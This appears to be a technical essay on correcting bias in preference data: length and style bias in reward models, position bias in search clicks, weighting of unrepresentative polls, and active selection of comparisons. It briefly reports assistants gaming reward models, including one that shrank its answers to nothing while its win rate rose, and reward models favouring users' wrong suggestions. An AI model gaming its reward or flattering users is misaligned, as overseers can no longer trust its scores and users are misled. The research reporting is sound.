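Rewriting an answer can roughly separate length from content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make answers longer without changing anything else, then shorten them again, so that both versions had been rewritten. They did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three human judgments per pair.

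Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, but the majority of judges preferred it only 33.7% of the time. Padding alone seems to put people off, although people chose longer responses more often than not in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, where longer answers probably also had more content.

To correct the reward models, the researchers created new training pairs. They took a response that people had rejected, had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature, and kept the original winner as the winner. Training on 500 such pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness gave these results:

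| Preference for the version with more of the feature | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

The preference for vague answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, dropped by only about 0.9%.

The result for length is weaker than it looks, because a reward model can prefer longer answers at the right overall rate but in the wrong cases. The model's disagreement with the human majority on length fell by 3.6 points. A model that chose between the two versions at random would improve by about five points if its rate of picking the longer one fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on length alone, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The evidence for jargon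 and vagueness is better, since disagreement fell by 17 and 23 points and neither interval included zero, although the judges for vagueness were three of the researchers.

The new pairs contain no new human choices. The developer decides that the added feature makes a response worse, and the reward model learns to penalize it. For list formatting, the reward models already matched people's overall preference, and the training overcorrected them. Their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, although both increases could be due to chance. The developer needs fresh human judgments to know which features to correct, and by how much.

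### Editing internal features

A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, before turning it into a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for length in these numbers. They averaged the activations for wordy correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to get a direction p. For any response with activations h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

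corrected h = h − (p · h)p

The method assumes that a single direction captures most of the bias. The developer doesn't need to know whether the reward model favors long answers or penalizes them, which is useful because models differ in this. Fein and colleagues compared incorrect answers, averaging 184 words, with concise correct answers of 171 words and wordy correct answers of 477. A reward model that judges correctness should pick the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several newer models chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias and had apparently overcorrected.

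The edit narrowed the gap in both directions. On RewardBench 2, a more recent version of the benchmark, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model and rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for a model that had penalized wordiness. When the edited reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new math problems, average accuracy, which measures correct answers rather than a judge's approval, rose slightly from 62.1% to 62.8%.

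Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons instead. They found neurons whose activity rose or fell with length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixed each of these, less than 2% of all neurons, at its median value. They compared the edit with the fixed penalty and with local regression, which uses responses of similar length to estimate the part of the reward that varies with length, then subtracts it. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the larger of their two reward models, FsfairX.

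| Method | All pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.7% | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Neuron edit | 86.8% | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 89.7% | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| Local regression | 90.1% | 93.5% | 86.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues present the neuron edit's lack of trade-offs as its main advantage. For this reward model, the edit avoided trade-offs mostly by changing very little. The cruder methods gained far more on short answers than they lost on long ones.

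The edit did worse on paragraph count. When the better response had fewer paragraphs, the edit lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 74.9% for FsfairX and from 90.7% to 89.6% for the smaller model. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the edits for different biases interfere with one another.

The edit had more effect on the smaller reward model. When that model labeled new training data, it picked the longer response 54.9% of the time before the edit and 51.7% afterwards. With the fixed penalty, it picked the longer response 25.7% of the time, so the penalty replaced a mild bias towards longer responses with a strong bias against them.

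### When the longer answer is the right one

Correcting for length or style does the most harm where people have good reason to want a longer answer or a particular style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) corrected a reward model by reweighting its 74,508 training comparisons. They estimated how each comparison affected performance on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in both plain and elaborate styles. They then gave more weight to comparisons that would reduce the model's reliance on style and retrained it. For the roughly 5% of comparisons that received negative weights, they swapped the winner and the loser.

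| Accuracy on RM-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Correct answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same, for safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 52.2% |

Average accuracy barely changed. The last row covers requests that sound risky but that an assistant should answer. Good responses to these requests explain something, while bad ones are often brief refusals, so a reward model that has learned to discount length loses a useful clue. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small group of training comparisons in which the losing response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment.

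They then set separate targets for five types of prompt. Accuracy where style misleads rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, the loss where style helps shrank from 14.0 points to 5.6, and overall accuracy improved by 1.7 points. But the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. They also used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gains may be less general than they look.

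### Biases that remain

After a correction for one feature, others still predict the scores. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, the Arena team noticed that newer chatbots sounded more emotional. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, therefore added emoji counts and positive or negative tone to the regression. Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational too, since a cheerful answer may also be better.

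Correcting one bias can strengthen another. When Shinoda and colleagues trained an assistant on labels from their smaller reward model, its answers contained an average of 0.50 exclamation marks. The average rose to 0.66 with the fixed penalty on length and to 0.62 with local regression. It didn't rise with the larger reward model. Fein and colleagues offer a likely explanation: spurious features are correlated with quality and with one another, so removing one tends to shift the bias to another.

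Some biases can't be corrected with a simple edit. Fein and colleagues could reduce the effects of length, hedged wording and, in some models, an answer's position in a list, but flattery was harder to reduce. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without it, the five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems.

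They also found that reward models gave systematically higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models, a bias developers would be unlikely to look for. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This resemblance is harder to add to a regression than length because no simple count measures it.

### Benchmarks and fresh judgments

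Most of these corrections have passed tests that used language models as judges. Zhao and colleagues used their reward models to relabel data for training assistants with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained with the corrected reward model to the starting model 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the assistant trained with the uncorrected one, even though the former's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Shinoda and colleagues also used GPT-4 models to judge their assistants' answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that such judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so they are weak evidence that an assistant serves people better.

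Correcting the judge for length doesn't solve this, because the corrected benchmark assumes that answers should be compared as if they were equally long. In one of Shinoda and colleagues' tests, the fixed penalty raised an assistant's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much that assistant's users value the missing words, which neither figure measures.

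Bharadwaj and colleagues did ask people, but on too few pairs to settle the question for length. About 89 pairs had a clear majority, so the change in disagreement had a margin of error of 14 points. By the same formula, reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 2,000 pairs. Comparing the reward model's ranking of each pair before and after the correction would probably take fewer.

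## Correcting search clicks and opinion polls after collection

Nobody knows how much of people's taste for long answers is genuine, so it is hard to tell whether a length correction has worked. Search companies and pollsters have been correcting preference data for longer, and they can often check the result. A search company can test a corrected ranking on its users, and a pollster can compare a corrected poll with the election result.

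### Position bias in search clicks

Each click on a search result records a preference at almost no cost. But people look mostly at the top of the page, so a mediocre first result can collect more clicks than an excellent one further down. Researchers call this position bias. The simplest correction assumes that users click on a result when they look at it and find it relevant, and that its rank alone determines how often they look:

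click rate = chance of looking at that rank × share of users who find the result relevant

Suppose users always look at the first result but look at the fifth in only 25% of searches.

| Result | Click rate | Chance that users look | Corrected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| Fifth | 4% | 25% | 16% |

The first result gets twice as many raw clicks as the fifth, but after correction the fifth has twice as many as the first. Inverse propensity weighting makes this correction by dividing each click by the chance that users look at that rank, so a click on the fifth result counts four times. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the same arithmetic with selection probabilities that survey designers choose, but a search company has to find out where its users look.

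Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured how often users look at each rank. For seven days, a search engine for scientific articles swapped its top result with the one at a randomly chosen rank between 1 and 21. Because the rank was random, the top results that moved were as relevant on average as those that stayed, so any drop in clicks came from the position. For example, if top results get clicks in 8% of searches when they stay and 2% when they move to rank 10, users look at rank 10 a quarter as often as at rank 1. On this search engine, users looked at the least visible ranks about 12% as often as at rank 1, so the correction counted each click there about eight times.

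The researchers applied these weights to about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary logs and trained a new ranking model. They tested it on live users by interleaving, or mixing the results of two models into one list and counting which model's results attract more clicks. The corrected model won on 87 queries and lost on 48 against the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking. It won on 95 and lost on 60 against a model trained on the same clicks without weights. Both tests had many ties, but neither result is likely to be due to chance.

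This successful correction was post hoc, since the training clicks came from ordinary logs. But the weights came from a randomized experiment, so the analysts didn't have to guess how much attention each rank gets.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating how often users look at low ranks did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot. In the example, an analyst who assumed 50% instead of 25% would put the fifth result's relevance at 8%, which is too low but still better than the raw 4%. One who assumed 5% would put it at 80%. The simulations also showed the usual trade-off between bias and variance. The corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one with few clicks, because large weights make estimates noisy, but it kept improving with more clicks while the uncorrected one hardly changed.

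### Swaps in existing logs

Swapping results on purpose makes the search engine worse for the users in the experiment. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) instead use swaps that many companies already have in their logs, a method they call intervention harvesting. Companies routinely compare ranking models by assigning each search to one of them at random. If one model puts a document second and the other puts it fifth, chance decides where the user sees it. Over many such documents, click rates of 6% in second place and 3% in fifth would mean that users look at the fifth result half as often as the second.

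They checked the method against deliberate swaps on two search engines. On the one for scientific papers, three ranking models put only 7% of documents in the same position, so nearly all the data were useful. The harvested estimates mostly fell within the swap experiment's confidence interval and were more precise for the same number of searches.

Google Drive's search was a harder test, because its two models showed the same top five results for 75% of queries. Harvesting's estimates still closely matched those from deliberate swaps. An alternative method that modeled relevance and estimated it together with position bias was far off on the same data. Harvesting needed no model of relevance because the old logs contained randomization that the company had introduced for another purpose.

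The random assignment is essential. If a company replaces one ranking model with another in June, clicks from May and July may differ because people searched for different things.

Logs without any swaps are much less useful, because an analyst can't separate the effects of position and relevance on clicks if each document always appears in the same place. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) proved in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that the type of model many companies use to separate these effects needs either documents that change places or similar documents at different ranks. In the second case, the analyst must also assume that similar documents are about equally relevant.

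Their simulations also showed a risk for companies with good search engines. The quality of the engine's existing ranking made no difference when the model described users correctly. But when the model lacked information that the engine had used to rank documents, its estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the engine varied its rankings less.

### The Baidu test

The Chinese search company Baidu provided the data for a much larger test, with records of 1.2 billion searches and expert ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. The researchers who released the dataset in 2022 tried four corrections for position bias, and none did better overall than training on raw clicks.

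*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) found flaws in that test. The test used a measure that rewards putting highly rated results near the top, and all of its models scored below 6.69, the score for a random ordering. One correction took its weights from a software package instead of Baidu's own clicks. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for.

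Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, estimated position bias from Baidu's logs and repeated the test. They found strong bias with both intervention harvesting and a model-based method. Correcting for this bias improved click predictions consistently, but it did not consistently improve rankings as judged by the experts. The table compares training on raw clicks with inverse propensity weighting. The small models learned from about 1.8 million searches, and the language models from a larger part of the dataset.

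| Model and training method | Raw clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small model, whole list of results | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole list of results | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Some other corrections did slightly better. One that estimated attention and relevance together raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46 for the language model trained on one result at a time. But for the small models, training on whole lists improved scores more than any correction did.

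BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching formula that uses no clicks, scored 9.54, beating every model trained on clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input. Training on clicks had apparently led these models to discount information that matched the experts' ratings.

### Poor corrections or a poor yardstick

One explanation is that the corrections were too simple. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that only about 1.2% of Baidu searches with any clicks had more than two. People stop when they have found what they need, so they can see a good result without clicking it. The researchers added a second weight to allow for this. On a scale where 1 is the experts' ideal order, raw clicks scored 0.4948, ordinary position weights scored 0.4925, and the two weights together scored 0.5020, a small but statistically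 significant improvement.

In *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the bias in clicks to page features other than position. For example, a result with a video takes up more of the screen and often attracts more clicks whatever its rank. They propose learning from the data how such features affect clicks instead of assuming that only position matters.

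Users also differ, so *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes weights that depend on who is searching. In the earlier example, suppose half the users are thorough and look at the fifth result 40% of the time, while the other half are hasty and look at it 10% of the time, for an average of 25%. If 18% of the thorough users and 8% of the hasty ones find the result relevant, the click rate is 4%, as before. The standard correction still gives a relevance of 16%, but the true average is 13%. The estimate is too high because the users who look at the result more often are also more likely to find it relevant.

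Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025) report in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* that their method beat earlier corrections on both benchmark and industrial data. It uses variation in a document's position that the ranking process doesn't explain, much as harvesting uses random assignment. The analyst has to assume that this variation is unrelated to relevance.

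Alternatively, the corrections may have worked, and the expert ratings may be a poor test of them. Joachims and colleagues had argued that experts must guess what people meant by a query, while the users who click know. Hager and colleagues consider disagreement between experts and users one possible reason for their results, among others. The experts also rated documents from far below the top ten, which were not in the training data, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared there.

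A later study supports the rival explanation only in part. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), the same group that proposed the second weight, trained one ranking model on corrected clicks and another on relevance labels from a language model. They tested both against human ratings on a separate Baidu dataset.

| Query frequency | Trained on clicks | Trained on language-model labels |
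|---|---|---|
| High | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Low | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The researchers think that clicks reflect a document's authority and quality, which matter most for popular queries, where nearly every result is on topic. If experts and users wanted different things, training on clicks should have worked less well than training on expert judgments for popular queries too. The weaker results on rare queries seem to come more from a shortage of clicks. The best test would be to show Baidu's users both rankings, as Joachims and colleagues did on their smaller search engine.

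### Correcting an unrepresentative poll

Pollsters face a different problem, because their respondents may not resemble the electorate. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analyzed an extreme case. During the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, about 345,000 people answered polls on Microsoft's Xbox games console. About 93% of the respondents were men, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to an easy win for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

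The researchers corrected the poll using multilevel regression with poststratification. Poststratification divides the electorate into groups, estimates a candidate's support in each, and weights each estimate by the group's share of voters, much as in the earlier example of everyday and medical prompts.

Suppose 45% of men and 55% of women support a candidate. A poll that is 93% men puts the candidate at 45.7%. Weighting the same two figures for an electorate that is 47% men gives 50.3%, and the candidate goes from losing to winning.

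The Xbox researchers needed much finer groups, so they divided respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This produced 176,256 groups with about two respondents per group, which is too few for a usable estimate. The researchers therefore used a multilevel regression to share information between groups. The regression predicts support in each group from the separate effects of its characteristics. When few respondents have a characteristic, such as living in a small state, the regression pulls that characteristic's estimated effect towards the average for similar characteristics. The prediction for older women in Wyoming thus depends partly on the answers of other older people, women and Wyoming residents.

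The corrected estimate just before the election was within about one percentage point of Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. The poll's size helped, because the 7% of its 345,000 respondents who were women still numbered about 24,000. The choice of variables probably mattered more, because a person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well. Once the researchers accounted for these, it mattered less that the respondents owned a games console. The researchers also knew from 2008 exit polls roughly how many voters belonged to each group.

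The method makes the demanding assumption that, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. In a famous failure, the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots in 1936, got more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a landslide. The ballots had also asked people how they voted in 1932. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, found that reweighting the poll by this one variable would have picked the right winner, but that the corrected estimates were still badly biased. Weighting by past votes can't remove this bias if, for example, people who had voted for Roosevelt and since turned against him were more likely to reply than those who still supported him.

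### The vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* checked three American surveys against official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. The Facebook survey described earlier was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses, was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was off by 4.2 points.

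All three surveys weighted their responses, but in different ways. The Facebook survey weighted by age, sex and state but not education. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

Adding education to the Facebook survey's weights would have helped only a little. In Household Pulse, vaccination rates ranged from 39% among people with no more than high school to 67% among those with postgraduate degrees. Applying these rates to the Facebook sample's education mix gives an overall rate about three points higher than applying them to the real population, but the Facebook survey was overestimating state vaccination rates by 16 points on average at the time. Household Pulse was weighted by education and race and was still 9 points too high. People who answered these surveys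 apparently differed from those who didn't in ways the weights failed to capture.

Axios-Ipsos did better mainly because of its design. Ipsos recruited panel members by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Its sample matched the population's education fairly well even before weighting, and weighting reduced its precision only slightly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recruitment, because the surveys also asked different questions. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, while the other surveys asked whether the respondent had received it.

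The large Indian survey that was off by 37 points had already been weighted. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate for adults under 60, 24 of them too high. Seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 were too low, while nearly all the later ones were too high. An analyst who measured the error in spring and applied the same correction in autumn would have made most of the estimates worse.

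### The effective size of a biased sample

Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The term ρ is the correlation, across the population, between a person's value and whether the survey includes that person. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about 1/√N.

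The United States has about 255 million adults, and roughly 60% of them had received a vaccine by mid-May 2021. With the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses, the square-root term is about 32 and σ is about 0.49, so an error of 17 points implies a correlation of 0.011. This is tiny for social science, but about 170 times what is typical of a random sample.

The same break-even calculation as before then gives the effective sample size:

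effective sample size ≈ n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

This comes to about eight people for the Facebook survey, in line with the earlier estimate. The formula makes large populations look especially risky, since the same correlation causes more error as N grows.

But ρ can change with the sample size even when the recruitment method stays the same. If Facebook had recruited a million people in the same way, the error would have stayed at 17 points. The square-root term would have halved, so ρ would have doubled and the effective sample size would still have been eight. The formula also can't correct a survey by itself, because calculating ρ requires the true answer. It is most useful for working out how small the correlation would have to be for a large dataset to be trustworthy.

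Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey on the grounds that they built it to compare places and track trends, a defense that holds up better for some months than for others. Agreement between the survey's ranking of states and the official ranking was 0.31 in March 2021 and 0.78 in May, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The national error grew over the spring, so the survey's estimate of the trend was also wrong.

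### What the successful corrections shared

The analysts who succeeded knew a good deal about how selection had distorted their data. Joachims and colleagues knew that a result's position affected clicks, had a record of every position, and measured the effect by experiment. The Xbox researchers couldn't control who took part, but they had asked participants about the political differences most likely to matter and knew how common those were among voters. The pollsters who measured vaccination had no comparable variable. Age and education were available but explained too little of the difference between people who answered and people who didn't.

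Preference data contain both kinds of bias. A developer can randomize the order of responses, record it, and correct for its effect, much as a search engine corrects for rank. Correcting for who volunteers to judge chatbots is more like correcting the vaccine surveys, unless the developer knows which traits affect both volunteering and preferences and how common those traits are among users.

Outside checks were just as important, because measures calculated from the biased data can be misleading. On Baidu's data, every correction looked successful when tested on predicting further clicks. Official counts showed that the vaccine surveys were wrong, even though their margins of error were tiny. A developer can let users choose between the corrected and uncorrected systems, as the scientific search engine did.

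## Choosing which comparisons to ask about

The search engine that swapped its top results was collecting new data to answer one specific question. A developer can choose comparisons for a reward model in the same spirit. If the better response was also the longer one in every pair so far, for example, the developer can ask about pairs in which the shorter response is better. Active elicitation automates the search for useful comparisons:

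1. Fit the reward model to the judgments collected so far.
2. Score each candidate comparison by how much the developer can expect to learn from the answer.
3. Ask people about the comparisons with the highest scores.
4. Refit the model with the new answers and repeat.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward model describes each response by a list of features, such as quality and length, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results. Let θ be the list of weights and z the difference between the two responses' features. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a win probability of

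p = σ(θ · z)

Let y be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. If the weights are right, this slope averages zero. The more it varies from answer to answer, the more sharply the answers distinguish the right weights from nearby wrong ones. Because (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information in one comparison is

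information = p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

where zzᵀ, the outer product, is a grid containing the product of every pair of entries in z. The information from independent comparisons adds up.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even comparison and 0.09 for one that A wins 90% of the time, so with equal feature differences, the even comparison provides about 2.8 times as much information.

The condition about feature differences matters because a more lopsided pair can be more informative about the weight. If each step of quality is worth 1.10 points, a response one step better wins 75% of the time and one two steps better wins 90%. The first pair has an information value of 0.19 and the second has 4 × 0.09, or 0.36. Two identical responses split judges evenly, but the answer gives no information about the weight because z is zero.

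This formula compares one set of weights with others close to it. Information gain is more general. It measures the expected drop in uncertainty about which of several explanations is right. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that judges care only about quality or only about length. Under both explanations, a response that is one step better and one step longer than the alternative wins 75% of the time, so asking about that pair doesn't help tell the explanations apart. A response that is one step better but one step shorter wins 75% of the time under the first explanation and 25% under the second. One answer about that pair gives 0.19 bits on average, out of the one bit needed to determine which explanation is right.

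### Choosing a set of comparisons

The most informative comparison is often nearly identical to one the developer has already asked about, so it helps to score whole sets of comparisons instead of scoring each one separately. D-optimal design chooses the set that maximizes the determinant of the sum of the comparisons' information matrices. The volume of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of this determinant, so a larger determinant means a smaller region.

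Suppose the current model gives 0.55 points to each step of quality and of length, and the developer can afford 100 comparisons.

| Pairs with a longer, better response | Pairs with a shorter, better response | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 169 |
| 50 | 50 | 469 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first set determines only the sum of the two weights and the last only their difference, so each is consistent with infinitely many combinations of weights. An even split makes the region of plausible weights 40% smaller than a 90–10 split does. D-optimal design thus directly addresses the lack of overlap between quality and length, provided the model includes length as a feature.

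### From driving to language models

Much of the early work was in robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) generated pairs of driving trajectories designed to rule out as much of the remaining space of reward functions as possible. Their method found the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose questions actively, and they then ran a user study.

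*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to DPO. In each round, the system drew a large batch of prompts, kept those on which the assistant's responses were most unpredictable, and generated two responses to each. It then requested preferences for the pairs with the largest predicted score gap and retrained the assistant from its starting point on all the preferences collected so far. With models of about one billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, this raised win rates by an average of 1–6%.

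Picking the largest gap seems to contradict the information formula. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to catch confident predictions that are wrong, because DPO makes larger updates when the label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model gives A a 90% chance of winning, the update has a weight of 0.1 when A wins and 0.9 when A loses, while a pair rated 50-50 always has a weight of 0.5. For pairs of texts that differ equally, the confident pair therefore gives larger updates on average only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time, which is most plausible early in training.

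Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They generate five responses to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the win rate for every pair, and measure how far these win rates spread around 50%. They prove that a small spread limits the size of DPO's updates. Training on the half of the prompts with the largest spread gave length-controlled win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half, across two assistants and two sets of prompts.

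In Guo and colleagues' most striking test, the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, produced a slightly better assistant than the whole dataset did, with a win rate of 37.0% against 36.4%. The test shows that many labeled comparisons added little, which is useful to know before paying people for more. But the dataset's labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people label inconsistently.

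Active selection has also helped on problems with correct answers. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing pairs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After four rounds, a model trained on randomly chosen pairs solved 34.6% of the problems, and one trained on pairs chosen by a rule combining two measures of uncertainty solved 39.4%. On the harder MATH benchmark, none of the active rules beat random selection in the first round.

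### Stopping when the order is settled

D-optimal design aims to estimate every weight precisely, but a reward model used only to rank responses can work with imprecise weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore ask about a pair only while it is unclear which response is better. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated score gap from the gap's margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. If the result is negative, the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, so the order is already clear.

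Three common-sense rules would each pick a different pair in this example:

| Pair | Estimated gap and margin | Margin minus gap | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | −0.5 | Widest margin |
| 2 | 0.4 ± 1.0 | 0.6 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 3 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2 | Smallest gap |

The order of the first pair is already clear, even though its margin of error is the widest. The third pair has the smallest gap, but the model's estimate of that gap is already fairly precise.

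Zhao and Jun prove that the difference can be large. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and all the score gaps are 1 except one small gap, ε. A rule that selects the widest margin keeps returning to pairs it has already settled, and needs on the order of d/ε² answers. Their greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

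The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's public dataset by revealing the existing labels in batches of 50. A frozen language model supplied the features, and the reward model learned only their weights. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the smallest-gap rule started slowly and caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight new responses, two larger reward models scored the greedy rule's picks highest on average, although some differences were within the margin of error.

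In a simulation with known preferences, the smallest-gap rule did worse than random selection. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were hard ones that all depended on nearly the same combination of features. The rule used its questions on these and left many easy pairs unsettled.

The theory assumes that the features are correct and that scores are a weighted sum of them. The tests with real data also kept the features fixed, but developers usually train the whole network.

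### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present the evidence that casts the most doubt on the benefit of choosing comparisons. They used DPO to train four assistants with up to seven billion parameters, generating new responses throughout training. In each setting, they compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, using the same number of labels. The judges ranged from an old, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to GPT-5.

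Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and assistant, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the results, with win rates measured against the assistant before DPO. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task, judge and assistant | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
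|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the assistant. The extra time might be acceptable if people were slow and expensive to consult, but only if the assistant learned more from the chosen pairs than from random ones.

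The main benefit of active selection was stability on the harmlessness task, where some assistants collapsed. In one run, an assistant's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. Active selection avoided the large average drops in accuracy that occurred with random selection in three of the twelve harmlessness combinations. Each average covers only three runs, so a single collapse can account for a ten-point drop. Results on UltraFeedback were mixed, and in the last row of the table active selection caused the drop in accuracy.

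Oh and colleagues suggest that modern assistants already generate informative pairs, leaving little for a selection rule to add. Selection also can't supply a kind of response that is missing from the candidates, so prompting for varied responses may matter more.

Still, all the labels came from models, and the study tested only one strategy. That strategy favors pairs with large predicted gaps, so its failure is only weak evidence against Zhao and Jun's rule, which avoids pairs whose order is already settled. The failure does cast doubt on the earlier gains from Muldrew and colleagues' method.

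### What the current model cannot see

Active selection changes data collection, but it uses the current model to estimate which questions are worth asking. If the model is wrong, the selected questions can fail to reveal its errors to the developer.

Suppose the model predicts that A will win 95% of the time, but people are split evenly. The information formula uses the prediction, so it gives the comparison a value of 0.05 instead of 0.25 and ranks it below many others. The developer may never ask about it and never find the mistake. A rule that selects pairs with large predicted gaps would include this one, but it would miss pairs that the model wrongly rates as equal.

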